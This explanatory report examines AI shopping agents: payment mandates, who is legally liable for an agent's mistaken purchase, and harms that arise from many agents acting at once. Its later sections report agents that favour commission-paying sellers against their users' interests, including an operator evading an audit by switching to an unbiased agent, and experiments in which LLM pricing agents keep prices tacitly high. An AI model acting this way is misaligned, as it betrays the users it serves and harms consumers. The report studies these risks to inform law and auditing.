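AP2 lets anyone define a new condition by giving it a name, a data format and a procedure for checking it. If the airline's software doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat the check as failed, and the agent can then ask Ana to approve the basket directly. This is safe, but agents that use a new condition will often have to ask for approval until many merchants support it. The airline also has to put its baggage and refund terms into the signed basket in machine-readable form. AP2's sample basket includes a return policy, but nothing in version 0.2 checks it.

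A user's instructions can be hard to turn into checkable conditions. In one of AP2's examples, an agent buys two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 can enforce the price limit, but someone would have to turn "close" into a list of acceptable seats.

Even a detailed mandate can't show that the agent chose well. The airline and the payment companies see only the basket the agent chose, not the ones it rejected. An agent that took the first offer would leave the same records as one that compared forty offers, or one whose operator had been paid to favour the airline. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, but Wagman warns that business models change, and that a platform paid by merchants would have a conflict of interest its users couldn't see.

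Ana also has preferences she hasn't thought about. She probably won't forbid flights that land at 2 a.m. until an agent has booked her one. Each condition she adds also makes it more likely that no flight will qualify, and then the agent has to ask her anyway.

Richer mandates would therefore help most by specifying when the agent must ask the user. Wagman gives the example "Nothing non-refundable without asking me." For this to work, the airline only has to add whether the ticket is refundable, and Ana can then approve or reject any purchase she couldn't undo. The agent could still buy a refundable ticket for the wrong week, but she could return it.

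## Who is legally liable for one agent's transaction

Two days after her agent accepts the airline's $590 counteroffer, Ana reads the confirmation. The non-refundable ticket is for 17 to 24 May, although she clearly asked for 10 to 17 May. Ana wants to know whether she has a binding contract with the airline and whether anyone has to compensate her. The law treats these as separate questions, so a court could hold her to the contract and still order her agent's operator to repay her.

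Suppose her own agent bought the ticket without hiring anyone, the airline described it accurately, and she cannot use or sell it. She then loses $590.

### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. A company can be an agent because the law treats companies as persons. American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so Ana's "agent" is legally more like a fax machine than a travel agent. Researchers still apply the legal vocabulary to programs. For example, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses liability from a "principal-agent perspective".

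Software has no legal personality, so it can't own property or owe a debt. *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court. Anyone who wants the $590 back has to find a person or company behind the software.

Ana also loses a protection that she would have with a human travel agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that a legal agent has a fiduciary duty to act in the principal's best interests and avoid conflicts of interest. Software can't owe her that duty. Her operator could, but only if a court finds that the company agreed to act for her and did not merely supply a tool. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science has neglected loyalty and the position of third parties such as the airline, although both are central to agency law.

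Agency law protects third parties through "apparent authority". If the airline reasonably believes that an agent is authorized to make a deal, it can hold the principal to that deal even if the principal privately forbade it. Courts might extend the idea to software. Suppose Ana had privately told her agent to spend no more than $500, but the limit the airline could check was $900. The airline would have a good argument that she is bound by the $590 purchase.

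### Whether the ticket binds Ana

The main American rules for contracts made by software come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that purchases by a consumer's AI agent can therefore be valid.

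The federal E-SIGN Act (U.S. Code, 2011) similarly bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable, but UETA's official comments treat what a program does as the act of the person who uses it.

UETA's drafters mostly had simple programs in mind, such as one that orders more stock when a warehouse runs low. Their comments also anticipated software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by another law firm, Proskauer, identifies a weakness in the comments' reasoning. The comments find the intention behind a contract in the "programming and use" of the machine, as if the programmer and the user wanted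 the same thing. Ana's operator wrote the program and Ana used it, and their interests may differ.

Proskauer suggests that New York courts could apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance, since the state's own law neither mentions nor forbids electronic agents.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, offers a more recent template in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Its main rules for Ana's case are:

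- Article 5: a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed what the software did.
- Article 7: the parties can agree on how to decide whose action it was. Otherwise, the action belongs to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.
- Article 10: using an automated system doesn't excuse anyone from obeying the law.

UNCITRAL suggests deciding who "used" a system by considering who deployed it, who controlled its settings for the action, and who benefited. Ana's operator controls many of the settings, but Ana started the task and would get the ticket, so the purchase is probably hers. Article 7 of the Model Law connects the purchase to a person, while other law determines liability, including what that person owes or can recover. The Model Law also does not affect any claim Ana has against the company that supplied the system.

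Businesses can settle more of this in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. The terms are for deals between businesses, so they could cover a contract between the airline and the flight agent's company but not one with Ana.

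### Mistakes and unexpected output

UETA lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software. If Ana had clicked the wrong week on the airline's website and the site gave her no chance to correct the error, she could cancel, provided she told the airline promptly, returned the ticket and hadn't benefited from it. The rule covers only errors that a person makes, so it doesn't help when her own agent chooses the wrong week.

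Another UETA rule covers parties who have agreed on a procedure to catch transmission errors. If only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. This doesn't help Ana either, because the airline's message arrived intact and her agent accepted the wrong ticket.

That leaves the ordinary law of mistake, which makes it hard to undo a contract when only one side was mistaken. In most American states, Ana would have to show that the mistake was serious and that she hadn't taken on the risk of it. She would also have to show either that the airline caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

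Much depends on what the agents told each other. If Ana's agent asked for 10 to 17 May and the selling agent replied with the following week, she can argue that the airline had reason to know. The airline can answer that travellers often change their dates to save $50. If her agent asked only for a cheap week in May, she has almost no case.

Deciding what a company "knows" is hard when only its software took part in the conversation. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known, found no knowledge of a mistake, and refused to treat the trades as void. That approach works for a program with fixed rules but less well for a language model, because no programmer at the airline ever considered an offer like the one Ana's agent received.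 UNCITRAL discussed a general rule on state of mind but left the matter to judges.

The Model Law does include an optional rule on unexpected actions, article 8. The airline couldn't rely on the purchase if both of these were true:

1. Ana could not reasonably have expected her agent to make it.
2. The airline knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

The second condition again depends on the conversation between the agents. The first is hard to apply to AI, because Ana had no reason to expect this particular error, but agents are known to make errors and her operator probably warned her about them. If a general warning made every error "expected", article 8 would protect almost nobody. Ana has a good reply in UNCITRAL's guidance, which describes unexpected actions as outcomes a party would not have accepted, or would have accepted only on fundamentally different terms, had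 it known of them from the start. She would not have bought the ticket had she known it was for the wrong week.

She would have a much stronger case if the selling agent had given false information. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800 and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but it will probably discourage most companies from trying that argument again.

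### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important American ruling on shopping agents so far is about computer hacking law. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out, and Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

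Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, but the appeals court reversed that order in August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the Act applies to persons and that the Assistant is a tool. On the evidence so far, the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity did not access it, since its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

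Because the Act is mainly a criminal statute, the court resolved doubts against liability. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

The reasoning fits the view that Ana, as the user, made the purchase. But Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including negligence or other civil wrongs, and whether the result would change if a company had more control over its agent. Unlike Comet, many agents run on their operator's servers and contact websites from there. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service for users. The case went back to the district court, so the dispute between the two companies is unresolved.

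### Who might have to repay Ana now

If the ticket binds Ana, her obvious claim is against her operator. Proskauer expects courts to look first to the terms of service. Early makers of agent devices used terms that disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to cover claims against the company. A court can refuse to enforce terms that the company hid or that are grossly unfair. Proskauer also suggests that competition may produce better terms, as it did in 2023, when large AI companies began to protect customers against certain copyright claims.

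Without a useful contract, Ana could claim negligence, meaning that the operator failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < p × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of the loss without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent buys the wrong week once in every 1,000 purchases. The expected loss is then $590 ÷ 1,000, or 59 cents per purchase. If an ordinary program could compare the dates before each purchase for two cents and catch nearly every error, it would be careless to leave the program out.

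The operator would struggle to argue that such errors were unforeseeable, because so many of the shopping trips in Visa's test went wrong. Standards of care may also rise. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that courts may judge today's acceptable precautions careless once the industry settles on firmer rules. But American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses and send the parties back to their contract, which is another obstacle for Ana.

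Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for damage that an employee causes at work. Ana's software isn't an employee, but its operator could be vicariously liable if one of the operator's engineers carelessly removed the date check. If the flight agent's company had chosen the wrong week, Ana's operator could argue that it had hired the company as an independent contractor, and a business usually doesn't have to pay for an independent contractor's negligence.

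The closest American case on agency is against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. According to PYMNTS, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers that used it, which could make Workday directly liable. The ruling was preliminary and concerned discrimination rather than a bad purchase, but it shows that a company that supplies AI to others may not be able to leave all the liability with its customers.

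Product liability holds a manufacturer responsible for defects, often without proof of carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It will apply to products that reach the market after that date, and it makes defects easier to prove when the technology is complex. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. Ana might therefore have a claim if a defective agent deleted her family photographs, but she would not have one for the $590 ticket.

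American product liability claims usually fail too when the loss is purely financial, but they are more promising for physical harm. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has used a product liability theory against OpenAI. Frankfurt Kurnit expects others to argue that an agent was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Ana's operator couldn't use this defence, and neither could Ana if her agent harmed somebody else. The operator wouldn't be automatically liable, because it could still argue that it took reasonable care, that its software didn't cause the loss or that someone else was at fault.

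Ana might instead dispute the card payment. US credit card rules limit her liability for unauthorised use to $50, and card networks let customers challenge charges for goods that never arrive or don't match their description. But she gave her agent permission to spend the money, and the airline supplied what it offered. Wagman argues that dispute procedures don't clearly establish who should bear a loss caused by the agent's judgment. Even if the agent had broken its spending limit, it would be unclear whether the charge counted as unauthorised, because the federal definition refers to use by a *person* without authority. Her bank might choose to refund her anyway, but she can't count on it.

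So under current American law, Ana would probably lose most or all of the $590 unless the airline had reason to know of the mistake or her operator's terms were generous. The amount is also too small to justify much of a lawsuit. Bigger disputes may be no easier to settle. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, published by the arbitration provider AAA-ICDR, raises the question of what happens when nobody can clearly explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. Signed mandates would help with the evidence, but they wouldn't determine whether Ana or her operator should bear the loss.

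### Proposals for assigning the loss

Most proposals would settle this in advance. Here is how each would treat Ana's ticket:

| Rule | Who bears the $590 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The principal pays | Ana | A serious fault in the operator's software |
| The operator pays | Her agent's operator | Proof that she gave the wrong dates |
| Whoever could most cheaply have prevented it pays | Probably the operator | Proof that the airline could have caught it for less |
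| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, apart from any excess Ana has to pay | An exclusion in the policy |
| Legal personality for agents | The agent, as far as its money goes, and then Ana | More money in the agent's account |

Making **the principal** liable is the simplest rule for sellers, who can accept an agent's order without investigating how it came about. It also gives Ana a reason to write clear instructions. Burgess (2026) reaches a similar position in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, using Promise Theory, a way of modelling cooperation between independent parties. Burgess argues that responsibility lies with the receiver of a service or message, who is free to reject it. The agent's owner is therefore responsible for what the agent accepts, and the end user has "final responsibility" for using the service at all. Burgess makes exceptions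 for serious bugs and accepts that negligence can shift the blame.

Ana could have refused to use an agent, but once she used one, she could have caught this error beforehand only by approving every purchase. She can't inspect the model or add a date check. If she always pays, her operator's only reason to fix the problem is fear of losing customers, and Project Deal suggests that customers may not notice when their agent serves them badly. They would notice a booking for the wrong week, but might miss a fare that was $60 too high.

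**The operator** can test the agent on thousands of purchases, fix it and spread the cost of its errors. If one ticket in 1,000 is bad, full compensation would add about 59 cents to the average purchase, minus whatever the operator saves by preventing errors. That is far easier to bear than an occasional loss of $590.

The strongest objection is that many bad purchases begin with a vague request. If Ana asks for "a nice hotel" and dislikes the one she gets, the operator shouldn't have to compensate her. People would also take less care over their instructions if mistakes cost them nothing. Operators might respond by asking for approval so often that agents would save little time. A rule limited to clear violations of recorded instructions would avoid much of these problems, and it would cover Ana's dates. It would not help someone who runs a free, open-source agent at home, because that person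 is both the principal and the operator.

Liability could fall on **whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply**, whom economists call the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose, using invented figures, that the operator can check the dates for two cents per purchase, the airline can warn buyers about changed dates for ten cents, and Ana can read each basket in two minutes of her time, worth $1. The operator should then pay, because its check costs the least. Ana's precaution isn't worth taking, since it costs more than the 59 cents it would save.

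Negligence law uses similar arithmetic but makes a company pay only if it was careless. Under a strict cheapest-avoider rule, the operator would pay even if it ran the check and the check failed, so it would have a reason to look for a better check.

Wagman favours deciding in advance who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and cites the switch to chip cards as a precedent. Card networks changed their rules so that the party that hadn't adopted chips had to cover certain losses from counterfeit cards. A shop that still used a magnetic-stripe terminal when a customer presented a chip card, for example, could end up paying for the fraud. This gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

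The chip rule was easy to apply because anyone could find out whether a terminal read chips. It is much harder to find out whether an agent misread an instruction or the user wrote a bad one, and arguing over each party's costs could easily cost more than $590. A similar rule for agents would have to depend on facts that are as easy to check as whether a terminal read chips. For example, the airline could bear the loss if it didn't supply its dates and refund terms in machine-readable form. The operator could bear it if it received that information but didn't check it against Ana's instructions. If both did their part and her instructions were wrong, she would pay.

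Wagman points out that private standards are good at making systems work together but weak on liability, because each company involved would prefer that another bear the loss. That suggests legislators have a role in writing these rules, although card networks imposed the chip rule themselves.

**Compulsory insurance.** The law could require operators to carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers. Ana would get her money even if the operator were a bankrupt start-up. Insurers could also charge less for agents with good safeguards. But unless the policy pays regardless of fault, the law still has to say who is liable. As Wagman notes, risk has to be assigned before anyone can price and insure it.

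Insurers also rely on few of their customers having accidents on the same day. If one faulty update made an agent misread dates for 100,000 people, each with a $590 ticket, the insurer would owe $59 million at once. Insurers have little history for estimating that risk. They might set high premiums, which large operators could pay more easily than small ones, or exclude the failures that customers most need cover for.

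A legislature could give an agent legal personality, letting it own money, make contracts and be sued, as companies can. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots. The advantage is that an injured party could always sue the agent, even if the software had passed through so many companies that nobody could trace the fault. Burgess imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an object, then like a child and eventually as a responsible individual.

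For Ana, this could be the worst of the proposals. If her agent had $50 in its account, she would win a judgment for $590 but collect only $50. The operator could then start another agent, and would have less reason to prevent errors because it wouldn't have to pay for them. A legislature could require each agent to hold more money, but it could also protect people like Ana by requiring a deposit or insurance from the operator, without making the software a person. Current law is moving the other way. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, and AB 316 stops companies from blaming them.

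Holding operators liable for clear violations, backed by compulsory insurance, seems best for small consumer purchases. People remain responsible for their own vague requests, and operators pay for plain errors, which they can reduce. The chip precedent is more useful between companies, which can agree in advance on what each has to check.

### When sellers pay the operator

So far, Ana's operator has wanted the same thing as Ana and failed to get it. Now suppose the operator earns commission. Her agent finds a suitable ticket for $640 from an airline that pays no commission, and an equally good one for $700 from an airline that pays the operator $40. If the agent buys the second, Ana loses $60 and the operator gains $40. Every date is right, so the rules for mistakes wouldn't help her, and she would probably never find out.

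Proskauer raises this possibility and notes that AI companies already have licensing deals with publishers whose content their chatbots can feature. It doubts that a small conflict of interest would shift liability for a purchase from the user to the developer, but a larger one might lead a court to examine the developer's terms more sceptically.

Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty modelled on the rules for brokers and financial advisers, who face a similar conflict when some products earn them more than others. Operators would have to meet enforceable standards on whose interests the agent serves and how they disclose paid influence. Outsiders would also need a way to verify that the agent followed its user's mandate. Under ordinary agency law, a disloyal agent may have to hand over its secret profit as well as compensate the principal. If operators owed the same duty, Ana could recover her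 $60, and a court could make the operator give up the $40 commission.

The duty of loyalty would not cover honest mistakes. An agent that misreads a date is unreliable but not disloyal, so Ana couldn't use the duty to recover the $590 unless a commission had influenced the agent's choice. The airline's selling agent wouldn't owe her loyalty either, because it works for the airline. The airline has to describe its tickets truthfully but doesn't have to offer her the best one.

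The lightest version would require only disclosure. The agent could tell Ana, "We earn $40 if you buy this ticket," and let her choose. That works poorly when she has delegated the choice so that she doesn't have to think about it. A stricter version would forbid commissions from affecting how the agent ranks its options. The strictest would ban commissions altogether, but operators that rely on them might then charge users, and some people would lose a free agent that was still useful to them.

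A ban on biased rankings needs a test, because an operator could train a preference for certain sellers into the model without writing it down. An auditor could give the agent the same 1,000 requests twice, changing only which sellers pay commission. If the agent's choices shifted toward the sellers paying commission, that would be strong evidence of disloyalty. The auditor would need to repeat the test after each model update and make sure the operator couldn't recognise it and temporarily switch to an unbiased agent.

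## How harm can arise from many agents that each behave normally

Agents can cause harm together even when someone who inspected any one of them might find nothing wrong. Suppose Ana's agent acts in her interest, books the right week and buys the cheapest suitable ticket. She can still overpay if the airlines' pricing agents have all settled on high fares, even though nobody told them to cooperate. Prices can also swing sharply when fast agents react to one another. And if thousands of travellers' agents share a model or a data source, they can all make the same mistake on the same day.

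### When sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose n airlines sell identical seats on one route. If they all charge the price a monopoly would charge, they earn a total profit of M per period, and each gets M/n. An airline that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost M. Its rivals then notice and cut their prices to cost, and no airline makes a profit again.

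Whether the price cut pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value an airline puts on a dollar of profit next period compared with a dollar now. At a discount factor of 0.9, next period's dollar is worth 90 cents. An airline that keeps its price high earns

M/n + δ(M/n) + δ²(M/n) + … = (M/n) ÷ (1 − δ)

An airline that cuts its price earns M once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable if

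(M/n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With 2 sellers, the discount factor must be at least 0.5. With 10 sellers it must be at least 0.9, because a seller with only a tenth of the profit has more to gain by taking the rest.

A "period" here is the time that rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. The shorter it is, the less the airline discounts the next period, so δ moves closer to 1. If airlines discount future profit at 10% a year, the formula gives:

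| Time to notice and respond | Discount factor per period | Most sellers that could sustain the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.909 | 11 |
| One month | 0.992 | 126 |
| One day | 0.9997 | About 3,800 |

Software that checks rivals' fares every day therefore removes most of the reward for a price cut. But 3,800 airlines are very unlikely to keep fares high just by watching one another. The formula shows when high prices can last, but not how sellers would reach them without talking. Competitive prices can last too. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory doesn't predict which outcome sellers will reach, so researchers have to run experiments.

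The formula also assumes that rivals can see a price cut. The selling agent offered Ana's agent the $590 ticket in a private conversation, so other airlines might never have found out. Private bargaining could make tacit collusion harder, but the main pricing experiments don't test this, because every seller posts a price that its rivals or customers can act on, without bargaining.

### From learning algorithms to language models

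*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested pricing programs that use a simple learning method called Q-learning. Each seller's program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices that all sellers charged last time. The program usually picked the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried a random one, and updated the estimate after seeing its profit. In the basic version, two programs chose among 15 prices and could not communicate.

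The researchers measured the result as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means the sellers did as well as a monopoly. The programs reached 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

There is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, so their high profits probably did not come from a failure to learn to compete. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases prices were back to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced price cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%.

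The programs learned very slowly, though. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or more than 2,000 years at one price change a day. They began to raise prices much earlier, but few businesses would let software experiment with random prices for long.

Language models removed this obstacle because they are already trained when they are deployed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers over 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

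The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. A prompt mentioning that lower prices increase sales led to an average price of 1.69, while one that instead repeated the goal of profit led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without thinking about collusion.

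Fish and colleagues also went back to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by nearly the same amount. So what the agents wrote about price wars had a small effect on the prices they charged.

### Newer models

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. With the prompt that had produced the higher prices, the average price was 1.79. After two years of model development, profits were still above the competitive level, about 43% of the way to the monopoly level.

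Real sellers may use different models from one another. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market and gave them the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
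|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its sellers' prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed. The lost sales hurt both sellers and customers.

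Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. As a group, Lee's mixed markets did not differ significantly from the uniform ones, and the results for individual pairs of models are too noisy to rely on. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the average uniform market. In markets that Gemini shared with Claude or DeepSeek, Gemini raised the price and its rivals earned more by charging slightly less, so a regulator looking for the seller that led the increase would find one that gained relatively little.

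Lee's agents also differed from Calvano's programs in rarely punishing rivals that undercut them. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents responded to being undercut by lowering their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. High prices with so little punishment look more like inertia than collusion in the economist's sense. Customers pay too much in either case, but inertia should be easier for a determined competitor to exploit.

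Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent that was charging high prices with a learning algorithm that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm kept its price slightly below the agent's and earned 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell.

The same researchers found that how a seller sets up its agent can matter as much as the model it uses. In one version, two agents set a new price every period after seeing the full history, including the rival's prices, and customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. In another, the agents saw summaries of their own results and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods. Prices fell close to the competitive level, and customers kept 95% of the gains. In separate tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the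 history each roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level.

High prices also appeared with a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Two agents with reasoning switched off charged the maximum allowed price in almost every period, but that was a single run. Anyone monitoring a market for collusion would therefore need to know what information the agents receive, as well as their models and prompts.

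### The case that laboratory markets are too simple

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that most experiments make collusion too easy by giving every seller the same agent. The researchers used an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied one factor at a time. A "patient" agent was prompted to maximise profit over a long horizon, while a "short-sighted" one cared mainly about immediate profit.

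| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these differences weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The effect of patience may also depend on wording, because Fish and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit left prices almost unchanged.

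Critics can also point out that these markets have steady costs, no new competitors and customers who follow a formula. Fish and colleagues concede that their market leaves out many real-world complexities. An airline, for example, has a limited number of seats that become worthless at take-off, and its fares depend on fuel, season and connecting flights. These conditions make it harder to tell a rival's price cut from an ordinary change in the market.

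The critics are right not to expect a 22% rise in real fares. But many air routes have only two or three competitors, and Keppo and colleagues found the largest effects with that few competitors. Lee also cites some evidence from a real market, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software predates language-model agents, and companies began using those agents for pricing too recently for there to be much public data.

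Buyers' agents can add to the harm even when sellers have no contact with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. For example, if agents accept whichever offer arrives first, a platform could profit by selling faster access, and a seller could profit by buying that access and charging more. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it is unclear who would be held responsible for the harm.

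### Feedback between fast traders

Feedback occurs when agents' reactions to a price change push the price further in the same direction. Suppose a price falls by $1, and the selling this triggers makes it fall by another k dollars, which triggers another k² dollars, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total fall is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

Suppose each $1 fall in an asset's price leads agents to sell, which lowers the price by another k dollars. An initial $1 fall then grows to $2 in total if k is 0.5, and to $10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something else stops it. This can happen even if each agent follows a sensible rule, such as "sell if the price drops", because k depends on how all the agents react together.

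Even very simple programs can cause problems together when each one is working normally. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers raising their prices for a textbook called *The Making of a Fly*. One seller always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other then charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one reached $23.7 million before somebody stepped in.

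The best-known case in finance is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points during the day, much of that within minutes, and soon recovered most of the sudden drop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint explanation that September:

1. Shares were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to account for 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price.
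2. High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them again.
3. These traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.
4. The investor's program treated this extra volume as a sign that it could sell faster. In reality, few new buyers had arrived.
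5. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. As the fall spread to shares, many automated traders withdrew, and some shares briefly traded for a cent or for $100,000.
6. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses trading when a set limit is crossed, stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices recovered.

CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, disputed this official explanation, saying that the investor's orders were a small part of the market and that more than half of them went through while prices were rising again. In 2015, American authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) that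 his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the official explanation fitted the data.

In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of individual trades to study high-frequency traders. They found that the most active ones did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their programs kept doing what had worked on ordinary days, although it no longer helped. This is evidence against blaming the crash on a sudden software malfunction.

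AI agents could easily repeat the investor's mistake of treating trading volume as demand. Most x402 payments moved within groups of linked wallets, so an agent that relied on payment counts could badly overestimate a service's popularity. Agents could also push fares up by rushing to buy before the next increase.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Ana's agent doesn't sell her ticket when fares fall, so a collapse like that of 2010 is more likely in markets for things that agents can resell, such as shares or digital currencies. Language models also usually take seconds to respond, which leaves more time to react than high-frequency trading does. They might identify a one-cent share price as nonsensical, but if thousands of agents did this and stopped trading at once, it could make things worse.

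Recovery could be harder, however, when agents buy from hundreds of websites. In the 2010 flash crash, one exchange could pause the futures market, and the stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices. No single body could pause or cancel purchases across all those websites, and recovering the money would be harder still if the agents had paid by irreversible transfer.

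### The same mistake at the same time

Suppose 1,000 agents each book a trip every day, and each has a 1% chance of getting the dates wrong. If their errors are independent, about ten travellers a day get a bad booking. The chance that 30 or more do is less than one in a million, so hotels and insurers can plan for the problem.

If all the agents use the same model and always make the same mistake together, the average is still ten bad bookings a day, but all 1,000 bookings fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. Testing one agent could not distinguish the two situations, because its error rate would be 1% in both.

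Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. For N agents with an error rate p and a correlation ρ between any two agents' errors,

variance in the number of errors = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

| Correlation between errors | Average bad bookings a day | Typical variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
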